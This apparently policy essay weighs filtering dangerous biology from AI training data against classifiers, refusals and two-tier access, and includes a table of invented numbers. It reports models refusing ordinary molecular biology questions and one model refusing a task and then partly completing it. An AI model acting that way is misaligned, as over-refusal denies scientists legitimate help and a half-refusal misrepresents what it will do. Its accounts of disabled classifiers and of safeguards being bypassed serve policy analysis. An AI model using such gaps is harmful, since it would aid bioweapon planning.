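Wei's claim about narrow filters agrees with Anthropic's published experiment, but that experiment tested one filter on a medium-sized model, and researchers have since developed stronger methods. The claim about broad filters matters most for science, and there is little evidence on it. O'Brien and colleagues' broad filter did little damage in the biology subjects they tested, but even their unfiltered model was far too weak to help a working scientist, so filtering could not have made it much less useful to one.

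It is also unclear whether filtering still works in the largest models, because the encouraging trend that Rathi and Radford found comes from small ones. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power. Anthropic could do this study more easily, and if it already has, it should publish the results.

Another, purely logical argument against filtering is that it would be redundant. Even with a perfect filter, the model could still find dangerous pages on the web, so the developer would need a way to stop it from using them. If that protection worked, the argument goes, it would also stop misuse of the model's stored knowledge.

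This is unconvincing because the other protection can fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological classifiers on platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. It also switched off logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anthropic fixed this in April 2026 and wrote that, before then, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. When it later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. For a closed service, the best reason to filter training data is that it adds a second defense that still works when the first fails, since a wrong setting can't restore knowledge that a model never learned.

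### What scientists stand to lose

Leading models are now good enough at biology for both the risk and the benefit to be large. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. It also scored 56.2% on a test of the methods that any molecular biology lab needs, again higher than all the experts.

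The same knowledge helps scientists. SecureBio's specialists described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study researchers had done but not published. A graduate student without an experienced supervisor would gain a lot from such advice. A broad filter would probably remove some of the knowledge behind it, because the virology test covers methods that have both good and bad uses.

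But much of what scientists do with chatbots has little to do with dangerous methods. Anthropic mentions the company Benchling, which uses Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni, which uses it to analyze biological data faster. A model that had never read a virology protocol could probably do most of this just as well.

The alternatives to filtering also hinder scientists. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's questions on ordinary molecular biology, and over 90% of those on a test about high-risk human pathogens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made Fable 5 hand the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Wei's comparison leaves out this drawback. Refusals can also fail to withhold help. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it in the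 same reply.

Still, a refusal is easier to correct than a gap in a model's knowledge. The user can see the refusal and complain, and the company can loosen the classifier or exempt a laboratory. A user of a filtered model may never learn that anything is missing.

Hardly any specialized biology models have documented safeguards. Epoch AI counted 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards on 3.2%. The figure was 95% among leading chatbot models, but only about 17 of the remaining models had any safeguards. By Epoch's percentages, about six of those 17 filtered their training data. Around 23% of all the models have published weights.

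Filtering specialized biology models one at a time will achieve little because there are so many unfiltered alternatives. Epoch's count is less relevant to chatbots. A beginner who wants dangerous help needs a model that can explain, answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes, and most of the models in Epoch's survey can't do that. Design tools for proteins or small molecules are useful mainly to people who already know what to ask of them.

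### People who need to know

Wei counted the loss to life-science research. Other people lose out too, and how much depends on how wide the filter is.

A clinician who sees an unusual poisoning, perhaps once in a career, needs to know quickly how the substance acts, at what dose and for how long. A filter limited to details of harmful methods would keep this information in the training data, but one that removes the whole topic might not.

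Historians and journalists need to understand roughly how a method works, even if they have no use for the quantities. Someone writing about a state's weapons program has to judge whether a document describes a working project or a boast, and a reporter may have to judge whether material the police have seized could have done what the police say. If a model can't distinguish plausible claims from absurd ones, its users will have to trust the official account. Governments and companies sometimes exaggerate threats, and the toxin withheld in California turned out to be less alarming than its discoverers had feared.

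People looking for help are the easiest group to protect, because a careful filter keeps drug-safety advice and suicide-prevention text in the training data. A careless one could still hurt them, and would hurt some groups more than others.

Researchers outside rich institutions could lose the most from filtering. A virologist at a well-funded university who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask a colleague, search a paid database or apply for special access, but one at a small hospital laboratory may have only an open-weight model running on a local computer. Filtering that model's training data would hinder the second virologist far more than the first, even though both are legitimate researchers.

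### Is anything really withheld?

Defenders of filtering can reply that it censors nothing. The text stays on the web and in libraries, where people may still publish and read it, and the developer withholds only one program's help in explaining it. In this respect a filter is much milder than the injunction against The Progressive.

The reply has some force, but it is in tension with the reason for filtering. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic measured how much a model's explanations help people who already have the public text. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Everyone had the internet, and one group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Plans from the group with Claude scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the internet-only group, although every plan contained a critical failure. All the participants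 could read the same public text, so the difference came from the model's help. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

If a model's fluent explanations would help someone planning an attack enough to be a serious danger, they are probably also valuable to a nurse or a student, so a developer can't dismiss the loss to honest users as trivial. A better defense of filtering is that honest users can usually ask someone else, while a person planning an attack can't safely ask a teacher. Most doctors and university scientists do have someone else to ask, but a scientist in a small laboratory is much less likely to.

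The claim that filtering withholds nothing is a good defense of a narrow filter on weapons instructions, because almost nobody has a legitimate need to have those steps explained. It is a much weaker defense of a filter that removes most of virology.

### Secret lists and the right to object

People can't debate a filter they don't know about. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". Biderman attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright. The only good reason for secrecy here is to keep weapons knowledge from attackers, and neither of those motives serves that purpose.

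Even where secrecy is justified, it can be partial. Epoch AI removed the information on safeguards from its published database of biology models, since a list of unprotected models would help people who want to misuse them, and invited researchers with a legitimate interest to ask for it. Developers could likewise publish a filtering rule without its detailed parts and share those with such researchers on request.

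The companies also decide alone. A few employees choose a threshold, and millions of people then use a model that contains less information about some subject. When the US government's advisers asked for cuts to the bird flu papers, the scientists knew, argued their case and won. But if a filter drops a web page, neither its author nor the readers who would have benefited from it will ever find out.

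A developer could set up a modest appeals process by publishing its filtering rule by category, taking complaints from anyone who finds that the model lacks information it should have, and having a panel from outside the company review them. The panel would need a biosecurity specialist, but also a clinician, a historian or journalist, and someone from a poorer research institution, since a security team is least likely to think of those last three. Members would need access to a sample of the removed text. If an appeal succeeded, the text would have to wait for further training, but in the meantime the developer could supply it through a document search.

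This is a fair amount of work for a narrow filter that removes a few thousand weapons manuals, and a published rule and a yearly review would probably be enough in that case. A developer who removes a whole scientific domain owes the public more.

### A filtered model for most people and a fuller one for some

O'Brien suggested that a developer could avoid much of the conflict by training one model on filtered data and making two versions of it. Only a small number of scientists benefit from dual-use knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes mainly from the general public. Over 99% of users would therefore get the general version, which might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text and other sensitive material, and offer it only to people who register, such as biologists.

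Anthropic objects to this kind of scheme in its post on modules because a developer who wants one version with advanced virology and one without has to train two separate models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. But O'Brien's two versions share nearly all their training, so the developer pays for one large run and then a much smaller one on the missing text. The studies of how easily lost knowledge returns are worrying for open-weight developers, but they also suggest that the second run would be fairly inexpensive, though it might not restore everything.

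Anthropic already sells Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model. They differ in their safeguards but not in their knowledge. Fable 5, the public version, passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards reaches all of Mythos 5's knowledge. In O'Brien's scheme, they would reach a model that had never been trained on the material.

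Vetting is the first difficulty. Anthropic exempts organizations from some of its classifiers if it has an established relationship with them and has checked their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. These conditions are sensible, but a respectable institution can still employ someone dangerous, and intent is hard to judge even from the work itself. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that such cases are "incredibly nuanced".

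Theft matters more for the fuller version, because a thief who copies its weights gets the knowledge without any of the checks. Anthropic designed the security measures it introduced with Opus 4 to stop criminals and other non-state thieves, so a government's hackers might still succeed. The scheme reduces the risk of theft, since a company needs the general version on a great many servers but could keep the fuller one on a few. A thief who got only the general version would have to find and assemble the missing text.

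Access would also be unequal. A condition such as an established relationship favors large companies and well-known universities over small laboratories and scientists in countries that the company doesn't serve. Government rules can also interrupt access. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days to comply with US export controls, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). A hospital that depended on the fuller version would have lost it overnight. Developers could reduce this inequality by letting professional bodies or public health agencies vouch for individual scientists, and by not charging those scientists more.

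An open-weight developer could publish the filtered model and host a less filtered one on its own servers for vetted users. But it would then be offering a closed service for the filtered subject, which would not help a scientist who chose an open model to keep patients' data on site.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The value of a filter depends heavily on what other obstacles an attacker faces. The table uses entirely invented numbers to compare a closed service with an open-weight release over one year. Both models get the same questions from honest specialists and the same number of attempts to obtain harmful methods, and the same filter worsens 3% of the answers to the specialists.

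| Invented quantity | Closed service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist questions from honest users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Honest answers that the filter makes worse | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Attempts to obtain harmful methods | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get past refusals and classifiers | 50 | 1,000 |
| Of these, attempts that fail because of the filter | 25 | 500 |
| People who then succeed with another model or by retraining this one | 10 | 300 |
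| Attempts that the filter stops for good | 15 | 200 |
| Worse honest answers for each attempt stopped | 2,000 | 150 |

The closed service gives up about 13 times as much usefulness as the open-weight developer for each attempt the filter stops, because its classifiers have already stopped most attempts. This illustrates Wei's argument. The open-weight developer has no working classifiers, so only the filter can stop attempts, as O'Brien argues.

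These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If 20,000 of the 30,000 affected questions had come from vetted users with access to a fuller model, the closed service's figure would fall from 2,000 worse answers per attempt stopped to about 670. If its classifiers had a one-in-ten chance of failing completely for the year, the filter would stop 43.5 attempts on average instead of 15, and the figure would be about 690. If an equally capable unfiltered model were free to download, and 98% of the people the open-weight filter defeated switched to it, that filter would stop only 10 attempts, with 3,000 worse answers for each one. An open-weight developer therefore has the strongest reason to filter when its model would be the most capable one available, and much less reason when it is catching up with other developers.

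The comparison also depends on what each attempt would have led to. Most would fail because the person has no laboratory or gives up. Suppose that one in 10,000 would have ended in an attack. The open-weight developer would then accept 1.5 million worse answers for each attack it prevented, and the closed service 20 million. Accepting 1.5 million slightly worse answers is justified if the attack could kill thousands of people, but that is far too many to prevent a crime that costs one victim some money. Some worse answers would also do more harm than others, since a few of the 1.5 million would go to a doctor with a patient waiting. A developer can reduce that harm by choosing carefully what the filter keeps.
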